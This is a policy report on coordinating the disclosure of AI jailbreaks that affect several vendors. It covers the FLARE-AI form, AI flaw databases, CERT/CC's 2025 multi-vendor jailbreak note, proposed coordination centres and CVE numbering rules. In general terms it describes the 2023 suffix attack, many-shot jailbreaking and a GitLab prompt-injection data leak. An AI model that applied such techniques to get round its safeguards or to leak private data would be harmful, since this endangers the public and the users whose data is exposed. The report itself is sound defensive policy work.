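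FLARE-AI is meant to deliver reports through direct connections between computer systems and through recipients' official email addresses. When it launched in July 2026, many organisations were not yet connected. For these, researchers got a list of recipients and a file, and had to send the file themselves.

One connection leads to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to manage its cases. According to Carnegie Mellon University, experts there review each report and arrange disclosure with the affected vendors if they think it is warranted. Those experts might think of D and the tutoring firm, which the software missed. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the FLARE-AI team, said a reporter may spot a problem in one model without checking whether other vendors' products share it. The list of recipients for a jailbreak like this one is therefore likely to stay incomplete unless someone with wider knowledge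 reviews it.

### What "stateless" means

Longpre and colleagues call FLARE-AI "stateless by default", meaning that a researcher can write and download her report without opening an account or leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server. Nothing goes to a vendor or a database unless she sends it.

This design has no central store of reports for attackers to break into, and no administrator who could publish the sender's report early or pass it to a company she would rather approach herself. Once she sends it, though, each recipient has a copy and handles it under its own rules.

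Because FLARE-AI keeps no reports, it has no earlier copy to match if another person reports the same jailbreak a week later, and the researcher must keep her own proof of when she warned each company. The paper also describes features, such as status updates for reporters and bulk downloads for recipients, that would require somebody to store information after a report is sent. So "stateless" describes the drafting of a report better than what might happen to it later.

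*You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) compares FLARE-AI to Downdetector, a website that compiles users' reports of service failures as they happen. The comparison is a little misleading, because Downdetector shows the public what people have reported, whereas FLARE-AI keeps no collection of reports by default.

### Whether it speeds up fixes

Longpre and colleagues have not yet shown that a single form leads to faster fixes, though it plausibly could, since finders would spend less time repeating themselves and vendors would have fewer missing details to chase. Their practical evidence comes from sessions in which security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. The sessions revealed confusing terms and missing options, which the team corrected. They leave FLARE-AI's effect on the number of reports, the speed of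 assessment and the quality of coordination to later research.

No public figures on FLARE-AI's adoption appear to exist as of mid-November 2026, four and a half months after its launch. A useful test would compare reports sent through FLARE-AI with those sent by hand, using the dates when each vendor received the report, reproduced the flaw and put a defence in place. Vendors would have to supply most of those dates because FLARE-AI does not keep the reports.

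An increase in reports may not lead to more fixes. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that reporting schemes need credible organisations behind them and often have to cope with a flood of minor issues. Bug bounty platforms already have this problem. HackerOne's volume rose 22 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, Ng reports, and HackenProof, a platform for cryptocurrency software, was receiving about 6,100 reports a month, 2.4 times as many as the previous December.

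Too many poor reports can keep a serious flaw from being reported. After receiving many poor AI-generated reports, Apple limited how many each researcher could submit. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* describes how the limit stopped an Italian company, Bynario, from reporting a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Apple later contacted Bynario.

Sending one report to many recipients could add to the work of rejecting worthless reports. If people send 100 worthless reports to 12 organisations each, the recipients have 1,200 to reject. Standard fields should help software sort them, and researchers who tested FLARE-AI suggested detecting duplicates by meaning instead of exact wording. The recipients would have to run that check because they hold the earlier reports. Requiring proof of identity would discourage some bad reports, but also some good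 ones from people who fear legal trouble.

### Four databases compared

Most of the details below come from Longpre and colleagues, who examined the databases' reporting forms between July and September 2025.

| | AI Incident Database | AVID | MITRE ATLAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Harms and near-harms involving AI | AI failures, vulnerabilities and harms | Deliberate attacks on AI systems | Vulnerabilities and other flaws in AI systems |
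| Main source of entries | News reports | Submissions from users | Reports of attacks | Researchers seeking a bounty |
| Process for sharing reports with others | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publication | Yes, usually after the news has appeared; interval not stated | Yes; interval not stated | No route found for submitted reports | Yes; interval not stated |
| Several vendors in one entry | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Probably |

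The AI Incident Database mainly records things that have already gone wrong. It covers both errors by AI systems and deliberate misuse, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026). Its form also accepts hazards that have not caused harm. But the database draws on the news media, so the hypothetical explosives jailbreak would probably not appear there until a journalist had written about it. By then, attackers would learn little new from an entry.

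AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, sorts its entries under security, ethics and performance. It would be a better fit for a jailbreak that has not hurt anyone. But the survey found no process for passing its reports to vendors, so the researcher should warn A, B and C herself and wait until the embargo ends before submitting anything to AVID.

MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, runs ATLAS to help defenders understand how attackers target AI. The ATLAS reporting form is the longest in the survey, with 15 required fields. It is better suited to a company's security team reporting a recent attack on the company than to a researcher who needs to warn three vendors about a new jailbreak.

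Of the four, only Mozilla's 0DIN has both a process for coordinating with vendors and a route to publication, so it could handle the explosives jailbreak before the public knew about it. It is also a bounty programme, so the researcher should check that its terms let her write to the vendors herself.

All four databases accept reports about any company's system, but a single entry may not be able to name several companies. The best evidence that 0DIN allows multi-company entries is its ranking tool, which counts the vulnerabilities that two models share and so must link some records to more than one model. The survey does not show whether the other databases allow them.

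If a database had separate entries for the same jailbreak at vendors A, B and C, it would look like three flaws, and readers could miss that the attack transfers between models. A single entry needs a separate status for each vendor, as in CERT/CC's 2025 jailbreak note, because A may have blocked the attack months before C.

The number of databases is still growing. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, presented SAFE, a platform for sharing information about AI incidents and near misses (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). Another database could capture events that the existing ones miss, but it will also divide the records further unless the databases exchange entries.

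### Would a public record help attackers?

Shayne Longpre, one of FLARE-AI's lead developers, argues for openness about AI flaws in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*. He says that people either email flaws quietly to the developer, where the reports disappear, or shame the company on social media, and that neither approach ensures that the flaw is fixed. Software companies also resisted hearing about security bugs, he says, until they learned that "sunlight is the best disinfectant".

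With a public record, customers could see which vendors respond to reports, and finders could check whether a jailbreak is already known. But a list of working jailbreaks, sorted by company, would save attackers from having to find their own.

Evidence from ordinary software suggests that attackers ignore most flaws in such lists. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports figures from VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on software. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI in the first half of 2026, only 14 (1.3 per cent) had confirmed attacks, about the usual rate. But attackers are getting faster at using the flaws they choose. The median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80 within a year. In about 23 per cent of cases, the attack came on or before the day of disclosure, so those attackers had little or no time to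 use the published information.

These figures may make jailbreaks look safer to publish than they are. Using a software flaw often takes skill and a suitable target, whereas anyone with an account can paste in a published jailbreak. Outsiders also cannot see most chatbot conversations, so they could rarely confirm an attack.

Much of the danger comes from the working prompt, which most readers don't need. A public entry could describe the general technique, the models and versions tested, when each vendor received notice, and what it did. The prompts and harmful answers could stay with the vendors and a few trusted testers. Some attacks, such as many-shot jailbreaking, are easy to copy from a description alone. The database's operators should withhold the whole entry for these attacks until the affected vendors have had time to build a filter.

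Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws, such as unreliable answers, in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It groups universal jailbreaks with security vulnerabilities and says developers should get advance notice of them. A public database could use a similar rule to decide when to publish each flaw, releasing an ordinary case of bias quickly but delaying a jailbreak that gets a model to give weapons advice.

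The hardest entry to write is for a vendor, C, that has done nothing. Naming C as unprotected points attackers towards its chatbot, but leaving C out hides the danger from its customers and gives C less reason to act. After the embargo ends and C has had a final warning, the database could say when C received the report and that it has not confirmed a fix, though this still carries some risk. If the attack produces chemical weapons advice, the record might have to omit the technique for longer, because the advice could harm many people who have never used C's product.

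Someone has to check entries in a flaw database before they are published. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software company JFrog examined 55 vulnerabilities published from a single online code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented flaws had still reached the US government's official vulnerability database. False jailbreak reports could be harder to catch, because a real jailbreak may work only some of the time, and the vendor may have changed the model before anyone tries to reproduce it.

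The US government may eventually run a database for AI flaws as well. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the existing vulnerability database, set up a voluntary reporting programme for AI. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* says the bill supports common definitions, technical standards and a national database. According to Knight, members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill.

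Supporters give different accounts of who would use the programme. The office of Rep. Deborah Ross, one of the bill's sponsors, says it would let AI developers disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. FLARE-AI's developers told Knight that a central database would let users compare the safety of different systems. If the database relied on voluntary reports from developers, the most candid company could look the least safe, so a fair comparison would also need reports from outside finders.

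## Proposals for an independent coordination centre

A form like FLARE-AI can send one report to several vendors, but somebody still has to notice which vendors are missing from the list, chase those that don't reply and settle a publication date. Several groups want an independent centre to do this for AI. In November 2023, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, set up a team to respond to AI security incidents. It wrote at the time that its research reinforced "the need for a coordination center in the AI ecosystem", though the institute was itself an obvious candidate to run one. *Position: Mind the Gap* (2024) called for an independent third party to monitor the reporting of AI security incidents and advise the organisations involved.

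### What the case for a centre depends on

People who want a centre rely on four claims:

1. Some serious flaws affect several companies' models.
2. Finders cannot reach every affected vendor themselves.
3. Vendors do not reliably pass reports on to one another.
4. A neutral body could pass them on at an acceptable risk.

There is good evidence that some flaws affect several companies' models. In FAR.AI's comparison, many of the same attacks were universal on both Grok and Gemini, although none was universal on the OpenAI or Anthropic model. A centre would be useful even if most attacks worked on only two companies' models. But nobody has measured what share of reported jailbreaks work on more than one company's models, so it is hard to say how many cases a centre would handle.

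The evidence that finders cannot reach every vendor is mostly testimony, such as Barton-Cooper's account of an unanswered email to xAI, and much of it comes from people who want a centre. The claim is strongest for companies that have built products on another company's model. As Longpre and Ruth Appel wrote for Stanford CRFM, companies often do this without the public knowing, so no finder could list them all. The claim is weaker for the best-known developers. The team behind the 2023 suffix attack reached four of them, and Microsoft reached six with Skeleton Key if it contacted every company whose model had failed. Longpre and colleagues also found that AI researchers knew less about coordinators such as CERT/CC than software security experts did, so researchers would have to learn about a new centre before it could help them.

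Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that competing vendors share reports with each other, and blamed competitive incentives. But confidential sharing would leave little public evidence even if it worked well, and members of the Frontier Model Forum say they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks. The evidence does show that an outside finder who reports an attack to one company cannot count on the others hearing about it. If Forum members promised to forward every transferable jailbreak they received, a centre would be needed mainly for companies outside the Forum.

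The claim that a neutral body could do the job safely rests largely on an analogy with software. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders has led software companies to release patches much faster. Part of that effect may come from the threat of publication, but a coordinator cannot credibly threaten to publish a method for getting chemical weapons advice. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) support disclosure centres for AI but warn that security practices may not carry over to systems that behave probabilistically. One reason, according to Cattell and Ghosh (2024), is that a problem in a machine learning model has to meet a statistical threshold before it counts. A coordinator that receives a single screenshot would therefore have to run many trials or trust that the finder had done so.

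### What happened when CERT/CC tried it

CERT/CC has coordinated at least one jailbreak case across several AI companies, so the fourth claim has had a small practical test. CERT/CC's April 2025 note on the case, VU#667211, covers two jailbreaks. David Kuszmar reported one that worked on eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. Jacob Liddle reported another that worked on all of these except Meta AI. Kuszmar had already reported a different jailbreak of ChatGPT, which CERT/CC published in January 2025 as *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*.

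CERT/CC reported that both jailbreaks worked on different companies' models with nearly identical wording, and took this as a sign of a systemic weakness. The table shows each company's part in the case, as recorded in CERT/CC's note.

| Company | Date of notice | Days before publication | Status for Kuszmar's jailbreak | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | None |
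| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not affected | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Unknown | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | Unknown | None |
| Microsoft | No entry | No entry | No entry | No entry |

Microsoft's absence is odd because the note lists Copilot as vulnerable to both jailbreaks. CERT/CC may have told Microsoft another way, but the record doesn't show it.

DeepSeek's entry is also confusing, because the note names its service as vulnerable to Kuszmar's jailbreak but gives its status as "Not Affected". In its statement, DeepSeek said it had concluded that the internal settings its chatbot appeared to reveal were made up, so no real information had leaked. It accepted that the finding was a jailbreak and promised to keep improving its protections. "Not Affected" therefore seems to mean that DeepSeek found no conventional software vulnerability, but a customer could easily take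 it to mean that the jailbreak had failed.

CERT/CC says that various vendors provided statements, but only DeepSeek's entry among the note's vendor entries contains one. The other vendors may have replied privately. CERT/CC last revised the note on 29 April 2025, four days after publishing it, so the note does not cover later changes.

OpenAI had been more forthcoming in January. The earlier of the two CERT/CC notes, both written by Christopher Cullen, quoted a statement from the company that thanked the reporter and said it was constantly working to make its models safer. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a company may feel less pressure to answer when it is one of eight.

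In its April note, CERT/CC explained the general idea behind each jailbreak without printing a working prompt, although it listed Kuszmar's own website as a public reference. It called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own". The case shows that a coordinator can warn competing AI companies, including a Chinese one, without asking them to join anything first. It is much weaker evidence that CERT/CC could safely handle a jailbreak that gave real help with a weapon, because CERT/CC never had to keep anything that dangerous secret in this case.

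### The Disclosure Coordination Center

In March 2025, Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would accept reports of almost any flaw in general-purpose AI, from jailbreaks to bad mental health advice. According to the summary for Stanford CRFM, finders would send the centre a standard report, and it would pass the report to whoever could help, such as the model's developer, a company that hosts the model or has built an app on it, a supplier of training data, or a government agency. The public would find out after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and handle vendors' requests for more time.

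The centre would use tags to decide who receives each report. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of Meta subscribing to "Llama 3.3", the tag for one of its models, and government agencies subscribing to "Impacts: Cybersecurity". If a finder reported a hacking jailbreak for Llama 3.3, the report would carry both tags, so Meta and the agencies would receive it. So would any small company that had subscribed because its product ran on Llama 3.3, even if the finder did not know the company existed.

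Tags work less well for models that nobody has tested. A report tagged "Llama 3.3" would not reach Mistral, even if Mistral's model had the same weakness, unless Mistral subscribed to a broader tag or someone at the centre added Mistral to the recipients. Tags also don't show whether a subscriber can be trusted with a report. An attacker could pose as an app developer and subscribe to the tags for every popular model. The centre would have to check its subscribers, and it would be safer to send the working prompt only to vendors that can change a safeguard and a short warning to the others. The published summary does not discuss either precaution.

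Stanford HAI described the centre as "a sort of public clearinghouse" of known flaws and what developers had done about them. In April 2025, Stanford HAI reported that the team was talking to partners about a pilot. But when Longpre, Klyman and colleagues presented *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* at the ICML machine learning conference later that year, they did not include the centre in the three main recommendations on their slides. They asked developers to set up disclosure programmes that would coordinate on transferable flaws, and gave a report form as the next step.

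That form became FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues had proposed a new centre, but they designed FLARE-AI to connect existing reporting networks "rather than competing with, or replacing them". The slides were brief, so leaving out the centre doesn't prove that anyone had abandoned it.

### The clearinghouse

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed in August 2026 would handle only jailbreaks of models already on the market, and would follow each one from the first report to publication.

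A finder could submit a jailbreak at any time of year. Staff would check the finder's identity, and the finder would sign the same limited secrecy agreement that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for companies' own bounties.

The clearinghouse would then grade the jailbreak's severity on a standard scale that all the leading developers had helped write. If an answer appeared to give real help with, say, a pathogen, outside specialists would check it. Next, the clearinghouse would tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a fix. It would also help the companies share defences, for instance by hosting examples for training filters.

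After the embargo, the finder would get public credit and a bounty funded by participating companies. The clearinghouse would publish figures for each model showing how often people found jailbreaks, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. Customers and regulators currently have no such figures.

FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, tests models for several developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies still dispute how serious its findings are and set their own timetables for fixing them. Independent grading is meant to solve this problem. FAR.AI could benefit if a clearinghouse hired it for this sort of work, although the essay doesn't suggest that.

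The clearinghouse would not be fully independent either. The companies would pay the bounties and help write the grading scale that sets their size, so each would save money if its own flaws got low grades. A simple remedy would be for every company to pay a fixed annual sum into a common fund, so that its payment would not depend on the grades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not say who would run the clearinghouse or cover its other costs, such as secure computers and specialists' fees.

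#### How the arrangements compare

A third option is to give the work to the government. CNAS wants the government's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency to receive and test jailbreaks, and to meet model providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The government would then choose a response in proportion to the danger, up to cutting off public access to a model.

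| | Disclosure Coordination Center | Clearinghouse | CNAS's government process | CERT/CC now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Routes reports; sets the delay before publication | Grades jailbreaks, sets an embargo, pays rewards and publishes figures | Tests and grades jailbreaks; authorises publication | Chooses its cases; sets a date and publishes |
| Funding | Not specified | Companies fund bounties; other costs not specified | Not specified, but presumably public money | US government |
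| Membership | Organisations subscribe to tags | Companies take part, but every affected developer gets a warning | Government agencies, with regular meetings for model providers | None needed |
| Access to dangerous details | Subscribers, subject to any checks the centre makes | Staff, specialists, affected developers and government bodies | The two agencies, which share information across government | Vendors, trusted experts, sponsors and infrastructure sites at risk |

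None of the three proposals would let the coordinator order a fix on its own authority. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say only that their clearinghouse could give regulators a basis for mandatory deadlines. Under CNAS's plan, the government would keep the power to restrict a model, and the testing process would inform its decision.

### Objections to a centre

#### Its files would attract attackers

A central store of reports is a target for attackers. Each vendor already keeps the reports it receives, but someone who broke into a centre could get attacks on every company's models at once. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by not keeping reports by default.

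The longer the centre keeps its files, the more a thief could take. If it received ten serious jailbreaks a month and deleted each one after 45 days, it would hold about 15 at any time, compared with 120 after a year if it deleted nothing. Many of the older attacks would no longer work as written, but a skilled attacker could adapt some of them.

A centre that only routed reports would not need to read the dangerous parts. The finder could encrypt the working prompt so that only the affected vendors could open it, and give the centre a general description and a list of models. The clearinghouse would carry more risk because it would grade jailbreaks, which requires seeing them work. Attackers would be most tempted by its shared examples for training filters, because vendors would want to keep them for years. Keeping the examples on a separate system would reduce the danger.

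CERT/CC's current rules for sharing details before publication are too loose for the most dangerous jailbreaks. It generally shares them with anyone it trusts who can help fix the problem, which often includes its sponsors and vendors whose products are not vulnerable. This makes sense for a software flaw that many people need to help repair, but the details of a jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent should go to far fewer people.

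#### Vendors might not join

A coordination centre can warn companies that have not joined it. In 2025, CERT/CC notified seven companies and published roughly on schedule, with a statement from only one of them. A company cannot keep a flaw secret indefinitely by ignoring CERT/CC's messages.

A coordinator loses much of its leverage when the attack is too dangerous to publish. It could still name a company that had not confirmed a fix, without describing the attack. That would embarrass a company with cautious customers more than one whose users hardly care about safeguards.

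Companies' support matters more for the clearinghouse, which would need their money and their agreement on a grading scale. The clearinghouse should warn every affected company, because the public is at risk whether or not a company has contributed. Companies would therefore be tempted to let others pay, since they would still get the most valuable service. The clearinghouse could reserve other benefits, such as the shared training examples, for companies that pay.

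Some companies have shown interest. The experts consulted on FLARE-AI included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Cohere and NVIDIA, though advising on a form commits a company to very little. Nobody from SpaceXAI was on the list.

#### Reports might create legal liability

A written report can show that a company knew about a danger, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this leads some vendors to ignore reports. They point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm from advanced AI, then backed away after public criticism. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any company had ignored a jailbreak report because of it.

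A centre would increase companies' legal risk in one respect, because it would keep a dated record of its warnings outside their control. But a company could not stop the centre from sending a warning, and ignoring one would probably look worse in court than answering it. Lawmakers could give companies a legal reason to read and answer reports by treating a prompt response as evidence of reasonable care.

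A coordinator can also reduce the finder's legal risk. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests that a finder dealing with a hostile vendor could ask a coordinator to pass on the report anonymously. The clearinghouse could run its identity checks and still withhold the finder's name from the vendor, but the finder would have to trust it to protect that name if a company sued.

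#### Other countries might not trust it

CERT/CC is closely tied to the US government. Its parent institute is a research centre sponsored by the Defense Department, and the Department of Homeland Security funded *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022), which works out a protocol for cases with many vendors. The machine-readable version of the 2025 jailbreak note lists "CERT/CC under DHS/CISA" as the issuing authority. Since CERT/CC's sponsors may see details before publication, a Chinese or European company could reasonably suspect that American agencies would learn about a jailbreak of its model before the company had a defence. Some American companies might have the same concern after the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

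DeepSeek's reply in 2025 is encouraging, but the jailbreak was mild and the company shared little information. Participation from China in vulnerability disclosure is uneven even for ordinary software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that Chinese firms disclose fewer vulnerabilities, and that 44 per cent of the CVE identifiers for their products come from VulDB, an independent issuer acting for researchers, rather than the firms. It links these habits partly to China's disclosure rules. A centre in the United States could warn Chinese companies, but would probably receive few warnings in return.

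Several linked centres might earn more trust than one. Each would accept reports in its own region and warn the companies there, sharing with the other centres only what they needed. This would put more governments in a position to learn about undisclosed flaws, so it suits moderate flaws better than catastrophic ones. For the most serious attacks, a centre could at least tell each vendor which governments had the details and hold those governments to the same embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not specify which government bodies they consider relevant, and a foreign company would want to know before joining.

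#### It might be slower than direct contact

The 2025 case supports this objection. CERT/CC notified Meta 12 days after the first five companies and notified X 33 days after them. The note doesn't explain the gaps, but CERT/CC may have had trouble finding the right contact, or may have learned only later that those services were vulnerable. X had 17 days before publication, while Anthropic needed 18 days to produce its new filter for Claude Fable 5.

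The delay matters much less if finders can contact companies directly as well as through a centre. Suppose a finder knows people at two of the four affected companies. She writes to both on Monday and copies in the centre, which takes two days to find contacts at the other two. The first two companies lose no time, and the others hear on Wednesday when they might otherwise not have heard at all. CERT/CC already recommends that finders make a good-faith effort to work directly with the vendor.

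The clearinghouse would need to state in its terms that finders can earn a bounty without reporting to it first and staying silent until it acts. Requiring this would repeat the mistake that the companies' own bounty programmes make now.

### Extending CERT/CC or starting again

The best first step is probably to extend CERT/CC's work. It already has long experience of disputes between finders and vendors, a team for AI security and a connection to FLARE-AI. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, told Carnegie Mellon University that the connection would let its experts examine a flaw "cross-platform", which most finders cannot do. A new body would need to raise money, hire specialists and persuade companies to read its reports while new jailbreaks kept appearing.

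CERT/CC would, however, need a restricted procedure for dangerous jailbreaks. Only affected vendors and a few named testers would see the working prompts, and CERT/CC's sponsors would have no automatic access. It would also need clearer labels for what each vendor has done. In the 2025 case, readers would have learned far more from "attack reproduced", "defence added" and "no reply" than from "unknown" and "not affected".

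A separate non-profit could handle rewards and grading. CERT/CC is funded by the US government and would be in an awkward position if it also collected money from AI companies and decided how much their flaws were worth. Separating these roles would also let CERT/CC warn vendors without waiting for specialists to agree on a grade.

This arrangement would fail if the sponsors insisted on seeing everything, if foreign companies refused to deal with CERT/CC, or if CERT/CC were too busy to accept most cases. Nobody has published figures on how many jailbreak reports it has turned away. Any of these problems would strengthen the case for a new body, perhaps based outside the United States or run jointly by several countries.

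CERT/CC could test the idea on its next ten jailbreaks that affect several companies. For each, it could publish the number of vendors that replied, the number that had a defence in place by the publication date, and the time between notifying the first vendor and the last. In 2025 that gap was 33 days. If CERT/CC could not cut it to a few days with FLARE-AI's help, companies and governments would have a good reason to fund a new centre.

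## Whether a transferable jailbreak can have a CVE identifier

When one jailbreak affects several companies, the finder, the vendors and any coordinator need a common name for it. Nicknames are unreliable, since Microsoft used two for Skeleton Key and only one of the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's 2025 note has a name. In software security, CVE identifiers serve this purpose, but the CVE Program designed them for flaws in particular products, so a transferable jailbreak is hard to fit into the scheme.

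### What a CVE identifier does

A CVE identifier is a catalogue number for a single vulnerability, such as CVE-2014-0160 for Heartbleed. It lets a vendor's notice, a news report and a customer's scanning software all refer to the same flaw. Each identifier has a short public record that names at least one product, describes the type of flaw and links to a public source. The identifier doesn't show how urgent the flaw is.

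More than 530 organisations, known as numbering authorities, assign CVE identifiers (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). They include software companies, coordinators and bug bounty firms. The authority with the most suitable remit, usually the vendor, gets the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root decides that one does, it tells another authority to assign the identifier, so a vendor cannot block an identifier by itself.

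The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability in two parts joined by a semicolon. The first describes a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second describes conditions or behaviours that allow "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". It is unclear whether the second part restates the first or widens it.

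A jailbroken chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent has broken its vendor's policy, even though it hasn't leaked anyone's data or stopped working. The jailbreak may qualify for a CVE identifier if that policy counts as a security policy, but it probably doesn't if it is only a content policy.

The CVE Program leaves much of the decision about whether a jailbreak qualifies to the judgement of numbering authorities. They should normally agree with a vendor that decides its product has a vulnerability. They should not normally treat a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific vulnerability in its implementation. If an authority still can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the problem.

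### How the rules count flaws

Two flaws are independently fixable if a vendor can repair one without repairing the other. Such flaws should have separate identifiers. An authority that isn't sure whether two flaws are independently fixable should assign only one identifier.

Other rules apply when the same flaw affects several products:

| How the products share the flaw | Identifiers |
|---|---|
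| They contain the same vulnerable code | One for all of them |
| They do not share the vulnerable code | One for each product |
| They use another product's function or specification, which has a secure way of being used | One for each vulnerable implementation |
| They use another product's function or specification, which has no secure way of being used | One for all of them |
| The authority is unsure which of these applies | Separate identifiers |

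Heartbleed was in a shared library, so products that contained the library shared one CVE identifier. Httpoxy affected software from many projects and received 14 identifiers.

Under these rules, an authority should assign one identifier if it doubts that two flaws can be fixed independently, but several if it doubts that two products share code. An outsider will often have both doubts about AI models.

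### Counting the 2023 suffix attack

The suffixes that researchers developed on open models in 2023 also worked, to varying degrees, on five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under the current rules, an authority would first have to decide whether this revealed a vulnerability. If it read the definition narrowly, it would find none and assign no CVE identifiers, because the attack took no data and disabled no service.

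The rule on imperfect detection could lead to the same answer. It fits filters, which detect harmful messages and aren't expected to catch them all, better than it fits training, which changes how the model behaves. Even if refusal training counted as a mitigation technique, it would be hard to call it fundamentally ineffective, because GPT-3.5 refused about 98 per cent of the harmful requests when they came without a suffix.

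If the authority accepts that a vulnerability exists, it still has to define it. The text of a suffix is an exploit, the tool an attacker uses to take advantage of a vulnerability, and it belongs to no product, so it could hardly be the vulnerability itself. Anyone with the researchers' code could also have produced new suffixes faster than an authority could assign them identifiers.

The technique would fit better in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), software security's separate catalogue of general types of mistake, than under a single CVE identifier. A single identifier would match how researchers talk about the attack. Someone could argue for one on the grounds that all the vendors used the same method, training a language model and then training it to refuse, and that nobody knew how to use that method securely. This argument resembles the rule for an insecure specification, but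 that rule concerns the specification of another product, and a general training method isn't a product.

The authority could instead treat each model's failure to refuse as the flaw. Each of the three companies would then need at least one identifier, because they did not share model weights and each could add its own defence. OpenAI might need one or two. A single filter in front of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would protect both, but OpenAI would have to retrain each model separately. The same applies to Anthropic's two models.

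| What the authority treats as the flaw | Identifiers for the five closed models |
|---|---|
| Nothing that meets the definition | 0 |
| The text of a suffix | 0 |
| The technique | 1 |
| Each company's failure to block the attack | 3 |
| Each model's failure to refuse | 5 |

Open models would add to these totals. An exact copy of Llama 2 hosted by a cloud company would share Llama 2's identifier. Vicuna is harder to classify because its developers changed the weights by further training one of Meta's Llama models. An authority that couldn't tell whether the two models still shared "vulnerable code" should give them separate identifiers.

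If jailbreaks are eligible, assigning a separate identifier for each company or model follows the rules most closely, because a record has to name a product and the companies' products do not share code. Like separate database entries, separate identifiers hide that one attack works on all the products. The authorities could explain the connection in each record, but the rules do not require them to.

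CERT/CC covered two 2025 jailbreaks in a single numbered note, with a sub-entry for each technique. Counting each affected service separately could have produced up to 15 entries instead of two. CERT/CC's page shows no CVE identifier for either jailbreak.

### The CVE Program's guidance on AI

The CVE Program has worked on guidance for AI since August 2024, when it formed an AI working group. In January 2025, the CVE Board (2025), which governs the programme, heard that the group was drafting a document on when AI-related vulnerabilities should get identifiers. Once the Board agreed on it, the document would guide what the programme told numbering authorities.

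On 1 October 2025, the CVE Board discussed the group's draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. It covered prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files, which can let a malicious file run code. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. Board members wanted more precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit, a distinction that is also hard to draw for the 2023 suffixes.

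Keller, who works for the security company Zafran, reports in *No CVE, no problem* that the group had tentatively separated prompt attacks into two types. Attacks that merely get past detection would generally not qualify for a CVE identifier, while those that expose personal data or reveal hidden functions could. His article is a second-hand account of early conclusions, so it is weaker evidence than a published policy. No final version of the playbook appears to be public.

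The rules of August 2026 are the programme's latest formal position. They don't mention jailbreaks, but they forbid authorities to decide a case solely by the type of technology, including AI. Board members had already discussed this principle in 2024 in *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of the programme's podcast, We Speak CVE. The 2026 revision also reworded the rule on imperfect detection, which is now close to the working group's reported view of jailbreaks. But the revision history doesn't connect that change with AI, and the rule applies equally to ordinary products such as antivirus software.

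Most of the programme's recent attention to AI has gone to the large number of software vulnerabilities that people now find with AI tools. More than 700 people registered for a forum on the subject in July 2026, according to the CVE Program (2026). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities they discover in software. It does not create a way to assign identifiers to jailbreaks of those companies' own models.

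### Forbidden text and leaked data

Prompt attacks can get CVE identifiers when they have a conventional security effect. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, lists one such attack on GitLab, a platform for storing and discussing code. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a discussion restricted to authorised people.

| | 2023 suffix attack | GitLab prompt injection |
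|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | Harmful text that the model should refuse to write | Another user's private information |
| Affected product | Models from several companies | GitLab |
| Affected versions | Model names known, but hosted versions could change without notice | 16.0 up to 17.6.5, 17.7 up to 17.7.4, and 17.8 up to 17.8.2, excluding the last version in each range |
| Repair | New filters or training, without a guarantee against new suffixes | Upgrade to a fixed version |

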